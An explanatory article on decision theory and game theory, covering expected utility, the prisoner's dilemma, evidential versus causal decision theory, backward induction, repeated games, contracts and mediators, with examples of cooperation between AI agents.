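# Decision theory and cooperation with AI systems: choosing when the outcome depends on other agents' choices

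## Expected utility when another agent also chooses

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. An agent here is anything that can weigh options and act, such as a person, a firm, or an AI system that pursues a goal. Game theory covers cases where the result of one agent's choice depends on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that the agents may then end up with an outcome none of them intended. Both fields help answer when an agent should cooperate, meaning that it gives up something and another agent gains more. Cooperating is sometimes the best choice given the agent's own wants and beliefs.

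### Acts, states and outcomes

The standard tool is subjective expected utility, to which the statistician Leonard Savage gave its best-known form in 1954. Savage split a decision into acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the agent's options. States are the features of the world that the agent does not control and is unsure about. An outcome is what the agent ends up with when it performs a given act in a given state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a walker who wonders whether to carry an umbrella. Without it the walk is very comfortable if the day stays dry and miserable if it rains; with it the walk is merely comfortable either way. Savage's formula for the value of an act f is

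U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s)

The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of the utility u of the outcome f would produce in s multiplied by the agent's probability P for s. Suppose the walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry without the umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 7 to carrying the umbrella, rain or not. If the chance of rain is 20%, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 8 and carrying it is worth 7. At 40%, leaving it is worth only 6, so the walker takes the umbrella. The theory is called "subjective" because both the utilities and the probabilities are the agent's own.

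Savage also proved that if an agent's preferences meet six conditions (one is that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), they fit the formula with exactly one set of probabilities and one utility scale, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Not everyone agrees that rationality requires all six. An agent who is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of C places B three quarters of the way up the scale from C to A. Utilities carry only this kind of information, so adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the preferences they represent. Without further assumptions, equal utilities for two agents do not show that they are equally well off.

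### The prisoner's dilemma

The expected utility formula can stay the same when the agent is uncertain about someone else's choice. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats games as ordinary decision problems that need no separate decision theory, with other people's actions as the states.

The game that has attracted the most attention is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story and the name. A prosecutor keeps two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Silence is the cooperative move and confession is defection. In utilities,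 with the agent's own payoff first, a convenient version looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the other player cooperating. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p, and defecting has an expected utility of 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever p is, so the agent's trust in the other player doesn't affect the choice. An agent who is 90% sure the other player will cooperate compares 1.8 with 2.8, and one who is certain the other player will defect compares 0 with 1.

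Defection is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it gives a player more than any alternative, whatever the others do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, players need to know only their own payoffs to reason this way, and nothing about the other's rationality. Yet two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

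In the many games with no dominant action, players have to reason about best responses. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player is making a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Either player gains 1 by switching from mutual cooperation, and a player who cooperates while the other defects also gains 1 by switching. A player who switches alone from mutual defection loses 1.

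An equilibrium can be far from what everyone involved wants. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent's utility is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for having picked the lower level, or 2 if they tie. Two agents at level 7 get 9 each. But the best response to 7 is 6, which gives 10, the best response to 6 is 5, and so on. The only equilibrium has both agents at 0, with a utility of 2 each and a worthless service. The bonus of 4 is large relative to a scale of 7, but with enough quality levels, the same collapse happens even if the bonus is a tiny fraction of the scale. They conclude that aligning each agent's goals almost perfectly with those of the people it serves does not guarantee a good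 joint result.

### Caring about the other player

The utilities in the table above are supposed to include everything each player cares about, so if a decent person would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the table does not describe that person's utilities. The numbers could instead be sums of money, paid to an agent who values each dollar that goes to the other player at some fraction w of a dollar of its own. Against a cooperator, this agent gets 2 + 2w from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Against a defector, it gets 3w from cooperating and 1 + w from defecting. Once w is above 1/2, cooperation is better in both cases, so it is the dominant action and the agent no longer faces a dilemma.

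Unselfish agents can face the dilemma too. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units of utility per dollar. Each also values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar, and puts no value on cleaning the other town's streets. If both give to the climate, the outcome is worth 40,000 units to each fund. If both clean their own streets, it is worth 30,000 to each. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the outcome is worth 50,000 to the first and 20,000 to the second. Subtracting 20,000 from each figure and dividing by 10,000, which the utility scale permits, gives payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same as in the table.

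An agent can come to cooperate in two quite different ways. Concern for the other player can lead it to cooperate by changing its payoffs. An agent whose payoffs are unchanged can also cooperate for its own benefit, but then the reason must lie in its beliefs. Behaviour alone often does not reveal which of these happened. Human twins, for instance, cooperate with each other in prisoner's dilemmas more often than strangers do, but there is no sign that they do so by reasoning about how alike they are.

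### When the belief depends on the act

The calculation with p used the same probability in both rows of the table. Savage's theory requires this, because its axioms are plausible only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. When they are not, arguments from dominance can favor the worse act. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who reasons that, pass or fail, the week will be more fun without studying. Suppose that if she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8, and that if she does not, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. The expected utility of studying is therefore 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

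Richard Jeffrey's theory, from 1965, builds this in by weighting each outcome with its probability conditional on the act. For the prisoner's dilemma that means replacing p with two numbers. Let p_C be the agent's probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and p_D its probability that the other cooperates given that the agent defects. Then

- cooperating is worth 2p_C,
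- defecting is worth 3p_D + (1 − p_D) = 1 + 2p_D,

and cooperating is the better choice exactly when **p_C − p_D > 1/2**.

Some values show how this behaves:

| p_C | p_D | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the partner will very probably cooperate if the agent does, but defection is still best because most of that probability remains if the agent defects. Cooperation is best in the second row, even though the partner is only slightly more likely than not to reciprocate, because the partner will not cooperate if the agent defects. If p_D is 1/2 or more, no value of p_C can make cooperation best. The other two rows describe an agent who thinks the partner will make the same choice as it does with probability q. Then p_C = q and p_D = 1 − q, and the condition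 reduces to q > 3/4.

The 1/2 threshold depends on the payoffs. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperation is worth 3p_C, defection is worth 1 + 3p_D, and cooperation is better when the gap exceeds 1/3. A little concern for the other player also lowers the threshold. With the earlier payoffs and weight w, the gap has to exceed (1 − 2w)/(2 − w), which is 1/2 for a purely self-interested agent, about 0.29 at w = 1/4, and zero at w = 1/2.

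### Evidence and influence

"The probability that the other cooperates, given that the agent does" is ambiguous. It could mean how likely the other's cooperation is in light of the news that the agent cooperates, or how likely it would be if the agent were to cooperate, holding constant everything that the agent's act does not influence. In the exam example the two readings give the same answer, since studying works by causing the pass. They can differ when an act is evidence about an outcome it does not influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this kind of evidence with a coin of unknown bias, where seeing heads on one toss tells the observer something about the next toss but does not affect it.

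Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an option should be judged by how good the outcome is expected to be, given that one chooses it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an option should be judged only by what choosing it would bring about. In their simplest forms, for an act A and states S:

- EDT: EU(A) = Σ u(A and S) · P(S | A)
- CDT: EU(A) = Σ u(A and S) · P(S // A)

The single bar stands for ordinary conditional probability. The double slash, notation from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, stands for the probability that S would hold if the agent were to do A. If A has no influence on S, P(S // A) equals P(S). Causal decision theorists have proposed several more careful versions of their formula, which agree in ordinary cases.

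In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is a copy of the agent or decides in the same way. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that the other will choose as it does, and that neither can affect the other. On EDT, p_C is 0.8 and p_D is 0.2, so cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and the agent should cooperate. On CDT, the agent must use the same probability in both rows, whatever it is, so defecting is worth 1 more, as before. Both theories maximise expected utility, and the arithmetic that leads to 1/2 is the same for both, but they differ in which gap they compare with it. EDT counts any difference between p_C and p_D, while CDT replaces them with causal probabilities and so counts only the part of the difference that the agent's act would bring about.

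In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno considers a player who cooperates because she believes the other player will match her move, whichever it is. If a rational choice is one that is optimal given the player's preferences and beliefs, then hers is rational, and anyone who calls it irrational has to find fault with her belief. The usual way is to require that a player hold the same beliefs about the other's choice whichever act she is considering, or p_C = p_D in the notation used here. Whether rationality requires this has long been disputed.

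Under the same definition, however, a dependence that the agent does not know about gives it no reason to cooperate. Bonanno imagines a player whose opponent, unknown to her, is a computer that receives her move and copies it. Cooperating would in fact get her 2 and defecting 1. But if she believes that the opponent will defect no matter what she does, defecting is the rational choice for her.

### Where a gap could come from

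The question is then what could justify an agent in believing in a gap of more than 1/2. The four main candidates are a partner who sees the agent's move and responds to it, a contract that ties the two moves together, program code that the players can read before they choose, and similarity between the ways the two players decide. In the first, the agent's act influences the partner's, so it can count as a reason under both CDT and EDT. The two theories differ over similarity without such influence.

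Some of these are easier to find among AI agents than among people, who cannot read each other's minds or meet exact copies of themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that copying is normal for software, so an agent may well face a copy or near-copy of itself, for example when several people use the same program to act on their behalf. Training with the same algorithm on similar data can also produce near-copies. Programs can also be open to each other's inspection, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that this can make cooperation possible where classical game theory predicts defection.

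*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that researchers can run experiments on AI agents at scale and at low cost, with stakes that mirror those the agents would face in real use. For a person in a one-off dilemma, p_C and p_D are mostly guesswork. With an AI agent, a researcher can put the same program through the same choice thousands of times, vary the other player's behavior or identity, and count how often the program cooperates.

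## What theory says about partners who choose after you

When the partner sees the agent's move before choosing, the move can cause the partner's response. CDT and EDT then agree, as long as the move gives no further evidence about what kind of partner the agent faces. The agent only needs to estimate how the partner will respond to each move.

### A single act of trust

Suppose an agent can keep some money or invest it with a partner. If it keeps the money, each ends up with 4. If it invests, the money grows to 20, and the partner either shares it, for 10 each, or takes it all. If the partner shares with probability s, investing is worth 10s and keeping is worth 4, so the agent should invest when s exceeds 0.4.

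Economists call this a trust game. In a common version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the first player passes on any part of a sum, the amount triples, and the second player chooses how much to return. If the first player must pass on all or nothing, and the second either returns two thirds of the tripled sum or keeps it all, passing the money on either doubles it or loses it. The threshold is then a 1/2 chance that the second player shares.

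In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the agent moves first and the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before. Cooperating is still best when p_C − p_D exceeds 1/2. The partner can follow one of four policies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the agent's move, or do the opposite. Partners who always cooperate add equally to p_C and p_D, and partners who always defect add to neither, so p_C − p_D is the probability that the partner copies minus the probability that it does the opposite. If the agent can rule out a partner that does the opposite, it should cooperate when it is more than 50% confident that the partner will copy its move.

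A partner's kindness alone doesn't give a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate. With these payoffs, a partner cooperates if it values the agent's payoff at more than half its own and defects if it values it at less than half, whatever the agent has done. A self-interested agent that is sure its partner is kind enough to cooperate gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it defects. Cooperating is better for the agent only if the partner treats cooperators better than defectors.

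### Reasoning from the last move

An agent can use backward induction to predict what a partner will do if the partner cares only about its own payoff. The agent starts with the last move, works out what the player there would choose, and treats that choice as settled when considering the move before. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner takes 3 rather than 2 if the agent has cooperated, and 1 rather than 0 if the agent has defected. So p_C and p_D are both zero, and the agent should defect. In the trust game, the partner would take 20 rather than 10, so the agent should keep its money. In both games, the two players end up worse off than they could have been.

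David Hume described the problem long before game theory existed. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each would benefit from the other's help. The farmer whose corn ripens second could help on the first day, but he expects no help in return, so he stays at home. His neighbour does the same the next day, and both lose their harvests.

The partner could promise to share, but when the time came it would still do better by breaking the promise. Game theorists call a promise or threat credible only if carrying it out would be in the player's interest when the time comes. Suppose an established firm threatens a price war if a newcomer enters its market. The newcomer gets 4 by staying out, 6 if it enters and the firm puts up with it, and 3 in a price war. The firm gets 10, 6 and 3 in those cases. If the newcomer stays out and the firm plans to fight any entry, they are in a Nash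 equilibrium, because neither gains by changing strategy alone. But if the newcomer did enter, the firm would get 3 by fighting and 6 by putting up with it, so the newcomer has no reason to believe the threat. Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such equilibria by requiring the players' strategies to be best responses to each other from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never reach.

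A binding contract can make a promise credible by changing what the partner gains from breaking it. Sometimes the payoffs make the promise credible without a contract. In the stag hunt, two hunters need each other to catch a stag, and a hunter whose partner goes after the stag does best to join in. If they move in turn, the first can safely go after the stag, because the second will want to follow. This doesn't hold in the prisoner's dilemma, where a second player whose partner has cooperated gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

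### The centipede game

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced a game in 1981 in which backward induction gives a much stranger result. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a version with a pot of money that starts at £2. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns choosing whether to end the game or continue, and the pot grows by £2 each time one of them continues. Whoever ends the game gets £2 more than the other. Ann can take £2 in round 1 and leave Bob nothing. If she continues, Bob can take £3 and leave her £1. If he continues, Ann can take £4 and leave him £2, and so on. If neither ends the game earlier, it stops in round 100, with £101 for Bob and £99 for Ann.

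In round 99 Ann would get £100 by ending the game and £99 by continuing, so she would end it, leaving Bob with £98. Bob could get £99 by ending it in round 98, so he would do that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round and implies that Ann should take her £2 at the start, which almost nobody who plays the game does.

Ann can also treat her first choice as an expected-utility problem. Let q be her probability that Bob will continue in round 2. Ending the game gives her £2. Continuing gives her £1 if Bob then ends it, but if he continues she can end it in round 3 with £4. Continuing is therefore worth at least 1 + 3q, which is more than 2 when q is above 1/3. Since all the amounts rise together, the same threshold holds for whoever is choosing, up to round 98. Under backward induction q is zero, so Ann does better by ending the game in round 1.

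### Does rationality require stopping at once?

Many game theorists have thought that q must be zero if both players are rational and this is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved a theorem to this effect for all games in which the players take turns and see every earlier move.

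The main objection concerns what Bob would think if Ann continued in round 1. According to the argument, a rational Ann would have stopped, so Bob may doubt that she is rational. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) points out that he may instead doubt that she believes he is rational. If he concludes that someone who continued once will probably do so again, he should continue in round 2. Ann can foresee this, so she should continue in round 1. The game theorist Binmore, who has pressed this kind of objection since 1987, holds that rational players would not necessarily stick to their backward-induction strategies after someone deviates from them.

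*A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) identifies the minimum that the argument needs. Each player must know that the players will be rational at later decisions, but need not know that they were rational at earlier ones. Bob must therefore be sure that Ann will choose rationally in round 3, whatever he has just seen her do in round 1. The critics say he is not entitled to that certainty. The requirement seems even odder in a long prisoner's dilemma, where two players who have cooperated for hundreds of rounds would each have to be certain that the other is about to defect.

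Aumann (1998) answered in *On the Centipede Game* that the proof for this particular game needs no claim about how players would behave at points they never reach. It needs only the assumption that, at the start, it is common knowledge that the players choose rationally whenever they actually get to choose. If round 3 were the latest round the game could reach under this assumption, Bob would know in round 2 that continuing would end the game in round 3 and leave him £2. He could take £3 at once, so he would end the game in round 2, and it could not reach round 3 after all. The same reasoning excludes every round except the first.

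This reply seems to save the theorem, but the theorem's premise is very strong. *The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger, 2001) shows that a small departure from that premise is enough to keep the game going. In its three-round version, Ann can take 2 and leave Bob 1, then Bob can take 4 and leave her 1, and then Ann can take 4 and leave him 3. If she continues once more, she gets 3 and he gets 6. Ann continues in round 1 because she expects Bob to continue, after which she plans to take the 4. She thinks Bob sees an even chance that she will continue again, which would make continuing worth 4.5 to him and ending worth 4. In fact Bob has guessed her plan, and he ends the game. Both players are rational, and each believes that the other is. But Ann is wrong about what Bob believes, and therefore about what he will do, so she gets 1 instead of the 2 she could have taken in round 1.

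Aumann himself called common knowledge of rationality an ideal condition, like an ideal gas, that people rarely meet in practice. His theorem also requires this knowledge to be absolutely certain. Brandenburger shows that if the players merely assign probability 1 to each other's rationality, to each other's belief in it, and so on, Ann may still continue. Ordinary probability theory does not determine what people should believe after an event to which they gave probability zero. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), a longstanding opponent of Aumann's claim concedes that it can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

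None of this gives Ann a value for q. If she is 40% confident that Bob will continue, continuing is her best choice, and she doesn't have to think either of them is irrational.

### Playing the same partner again

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players move at the same time in each round and see the result before the next round begins. The agent's move therefore can't affect the partner's current move, but it can affect later ones. Suppose the partner plays a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until the agent defects and then defecting forever. Suppose also that after each round the players meet again with probability δ.

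- Cooperating throughout is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).
- Defecting throughout is worth 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

The first is at least as large as the second exactly when **δ ≥ 1/2**. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so it is better only if the agent expects less than one further round on average. The arithmetic is the same if δ measures patience instead, with a unit of payoff in the next round worth δ units now. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with the same cut-off. Its only equilibrium below 1/2 is for both players to defect in every round, but many others exist as soon as δ reaches 1/2.

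Cooperation breaks down if both players know which round is the last. They will defect in that round whatever has happened, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. All real relationships end, but knowing this is not enough to start the induction. A shopkeeper and a customer can be sure that they will never make more than a trillion transactions, but they would have to know which will be their last, or at least the point at which another becomes too unlikely to matter. Each would also have to know that the other has reached the same conclusion. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

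### Doubt about the partner

The agent may not know whether its partner is a reciprocator. Suppose it thinks the partner plays grim trigger with probability m and otherwise always defects, and that δ is 0.9, so they will play ten rounds on average. The agent could defect throughout, or it could start by cooperating and, if the partner defects, defect from then on.

| | Partner is a reciprocator | Partner always defects |
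|---|---|---|
| **Start by cooperating** | 20 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 12 | 10 |

Starting with cooperation is worth 20m + 9(1 − m) = 9 + 11m, and constant defection is worth 12m + 10(1 − m) = 10 + 2m, so starting with cooperation is better when m > 1/9. Compared with constant defection, the agent gains 8 if the partner is a reciprocator and loses only 1 if the partner is a defector, because it stops cooperating after the first round.

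For other values of δ the threshold is (1 − δ)/δ:

| Continuation probability δ | Average number of rounds | Cooperate first if m exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1/9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1/99 |

In the one-off sequential game, cooperating was the agent's best choice only if it was more than 50% confident that its partner would copy its move. If the game lasts ten rounds on average, cooperating first can be best even when the agent thinks its partner is probably a defector.

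Economists call the range of m below the threshold the basin of attraction of always defecting. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that its size explains an important part of the differences in how often people start out cooperating, even in games with a fixed number of rounds, where backward induction predicts that nobody will cooperate.

### Tit-for-tat and its rivals

Under grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation for good. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had every program play every other. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod shared the results and held a second tournament with 63 entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

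With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating with tit-for-tat is better than defecting under the same condition as with grim trigger. An agent that defects once and then cooperates again gets 3 and then 0 over two rounds instead of 2 and 2, which leaves it worse off if δ is above 1/2. Axelrod thought that tit-for-tat did well because it is never the first to defect, punishes defection promptly, forgives once the other player resumes cooperating, and is easy for other players to understand. In his first tournament, the eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places.

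Tit-for-tat did less well in later tournaments. Organisers held several to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, and in the one closest to his original design, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty. The winner played tit-for-tat for six rounds to identify its opponent, then switched to the best response to the opponent it had identified. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) describes another of the anniversary tournaments, with 233 entries, in which the winning strategy relied on a team of programs working together rather than on reciprocity. Some observers complained that this broke the spirit of the game, since the prisoners are not supposed to communicate.

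Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. If two players use it and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any fixed chance of error, however small, eventually lowers their average payoff to what two players would get by tossing coins to choose their moves. With the payoffs used here, that is 1.5 per round instead of 2. The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. A formula that Per Molander derived in 1985 gives the largest share a player can forgive without letting others gain by being stingier than tit-for-tat. For these payoffs, it is half of all defections.

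How well a strategy does in a tournament depends on the other entries. If every other program ignored past moves, constant defection would win. An agent's best strategy depends on the partners it is likely to meet, so tit-for-tat's victories are evidence about the programs people sent to Axelrod as well as about tit-for-tat.

### How a small doubt sustains cooperation in finite games

People often cooperate for most of a long game even when they know which round is the last. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that this can be rational if there is a little doubt about one of the players. In their main model, Row and Column play a known number of rounds. Column thinks there is a small probability ε that Row can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise Row is an ordinary self-interested player.

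If an ordinary Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Column learns that Row is ordinary. Backward induction then applies, and both players defect for the rest of the game. When many rounds remain, Row would gain little from one defection and lose much more in future cooperation, so it keeps playing tit-for-tat. Column therefore faces tit-for-tat for most of the game whichever kind of player Row is, and does well to cooperate.

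With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, their proof implies that an ordinary Row always plays tit-for-tat while more than 8/ε + 2 rounds remain. If ε is 10%, that is 82 rounds, however long the game is, so in a game of 1,000 rounds Row plays tit-for-tat for more than 900. Column could still defect now and then, but the number of rounds in which either player defects is also capped, regardless of the game's length. These bounds are loose. In one case that Kreps and colleagues discuss, they expect defection only in the last round.

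Cooperation can arise even if Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because it benefits from the cooperation too.

However, the result depends on what the players suspect. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who suspect that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation more than exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation is then possible only if both have this suspicion, and even then there are equilibria in which neither cooperates. Fudenberg and Maskin proved more generally that, by choosing what kind of odd player the others suspect, they could approximate any outcome that is possible in equilibrium when the game has no end, however small the probability of meeting such a player. A small doubt therefore favours cooperation in the main model only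 because the odd player there is a reciprocator. That is at least a natural suspicion to have, and Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model with human players and concluded that it appears to predict their behaviour well.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem describes which average payoffs an equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game can produce. If δ is close enough to 1, these include any payoffs that the players could produce between them and that give each player more than the others could hold it down to. In the proof, the players follow whatever pattern of moves produces the payoffs and punish anyone who departs from it. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in two-player games this works even if every punishment has to be credible. The players punish for a limited time, and anyone who fails to carry out a punishment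 is punished next.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting, so any feasible pair of average payoffs that are both above 1 can be sustained in equilibrium. One example is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2. In another, one player cooperates in every round while the other defects in two rounds out of five, and both defect forever if either departs from this pattern. The first player averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. The exploited player accepts this because the alternative is 1. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, however likely they are to meet again.

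The theorem permits a great many outcomes and gives no reason to expect one over another. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Dal Bó and Fréchette, quotes a later remark by Fudenberg and Maskin that the theory of repeated games "does not make sharp predictions". In Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments, people learned to defect when no equilibrium supported cooperation. Their survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), finds that cooperation is more common when it can be an equilibrium, but that this is not enough to make people cooperate.

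The same problem arises for AI systems that learn or advise. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that agents that ignore the history of play can only repeat an equilibrium of the one-off game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting every time. The other equilibria all require memory. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves a folk theorem for language models that guide large populations of clients, so a wide range of outcomes is possible there too if the models give enough weight to the future. An agent with memory and a long future still has to work out which strategy its partner is following, and its best evidence is usually what the partner has done so far.

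## What theory says about contracts, mediators and readable code

Reciprocity works only when a partner moves later or plays again. If two agents meet once and move at the same time, neither can respond to the other's move, so a self-interested agent needs another reason to cooperate. A contract that penalizes defection can provide one, as can a mediator that plays for both agents, or programs that the agents write in advance and that can read each other. In each case, the agent signs, delegates or submits a program before the game, and this affects what happens in it. That effect can therefore count as a reason under both CDT and EDT.

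### Contracts

Suppose both players have signed a contract under which anyone who defects alone pays the cooperator 1.5. The standard game becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now gives the agent 0.5 more whatever the other player does. With a payment of x, cooperating gives x − 1 more, so it is the dominant action when x is above 1. If both players cooperate, nobody pays.

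A payment x below 1 can still help if the agent thinks the two moves are linked. Cooperating is then better when p_C − p_D exceeds (1 − x)/(2 − x). This threshold is the usual 1/2 without a contract and falls to 1/3 with a payment of 0.5.

The contract only works if someone enforces it. If the agent thinks a lone defector will have to pay with probability e, the expected payment is ex, which must exceed 1. A payment of 1.5 is enough if enforcement is more than two-thirds likely. A larger penalty can make up for less likely enforcement, but only up to the amount the defector has to lose.

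The players also have to sign. If the contract binds them only when both have signed, signing raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2 when the other signs and doesn't change it when the other refuses. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, a suitable contract or mediator can make that outcome an equilibrium. But they also note that the bad equilibrium remains, because an agent gains nothing by signing or cooperating if everyone else rejects the contract and defects.

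Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that unilateral promises of side payments do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Later designs therefore require the players to accept a contract before it takes effect, or let them build up their promises in small steps. Payments also have to be worth about as much to the recipient as to the payer, which is not true of an object with sentimental value, for example.

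An outsider can make the promises instead. In an example from Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), two users each choose between a fast server and a slow one. A user alone gets 6 on the fast server or 4 on the slow one, but if they share a server, each gets half as much. The outsider promises the first user 10 if both pick the fast server, and the second user 10 if both pick the slow one. The fast server is now dominant for the first user and the slow one for the second, so they choose different servers and the outsider pays nothing. The outsider can avoid paying only when the desired outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not, so the outsider would have to pay each player slightly more than 1 for cooperating.

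Contracts can also help the players while harming everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. If all sellers do this, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for each.

### Mediators

A mediator is a reliable third party that offers to play on the agents' behalf. It follows a rule that the agents know in advance, and it cannot make anyone use it. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, developed the theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. With the standard payoffs this gives:

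| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gives the agent the same payoff as defecting, unless the other player also delegates, in which case it gives 2 instead of 1. If the other player delegates with probability r, the expected payoff from delegating is r higher than from defecting. Delegating is therefore better whenever r is above zero, whereas an agent moving first in the sequential game had to be more than 50% confident that its partner would reciprocate. If r is zero, the agent is indifferent between delegating and defecting, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

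This assumes a perfectly reliable mediator. Suppose instead that it mistakenly cooperates for a lone delegator with probability f, and that a player who doesn't delegate defects. Delegating is then better only if r, the agent's probability that the other player will delegate, exceeds f/(1 − f). With a 10% error rate, that threshold is 1/9.

The mediator's rule also has to give each player a reason to take part. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2023)* adds a third option for the second player, a sacrifice that gives the first player 5 and leaves the second with nothing. A mediator that maximised the total would choose the sacrifice, since 5 is more than the 4 that mutual cooperation produces. But the second player would not delegate to such a mediator, because it can get 1 by defecting. The best the mediator can do is choose at random between the sacrifice and mutual cooperation,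 with equal probability. On average, the second player then gets 1, just enough to keep it from leaving, and the total is 4.5.

Agents can use a mediator without handing over the whole decision. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator (2021)*, each player chooses a move and says whether the mediator may change it. If both allow changes, the mediator replaces the outcome with one better for both, when one exists. In the standard game, two players who choose to defect and allow changes get 2 each.

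With more than two players, some might agree to abandon the mediator together. Tennenholtz reports that in any symmetric game, a mediator can achieve the best total payoff and leave no group of up to k players with a reason to defect, if the number of players is divisible by k factorial. For example, the Israeli parliament has 120 members, which is 5 factorial, so in theory a mediator could do this for groups of up to five in any symmetric game among the members.

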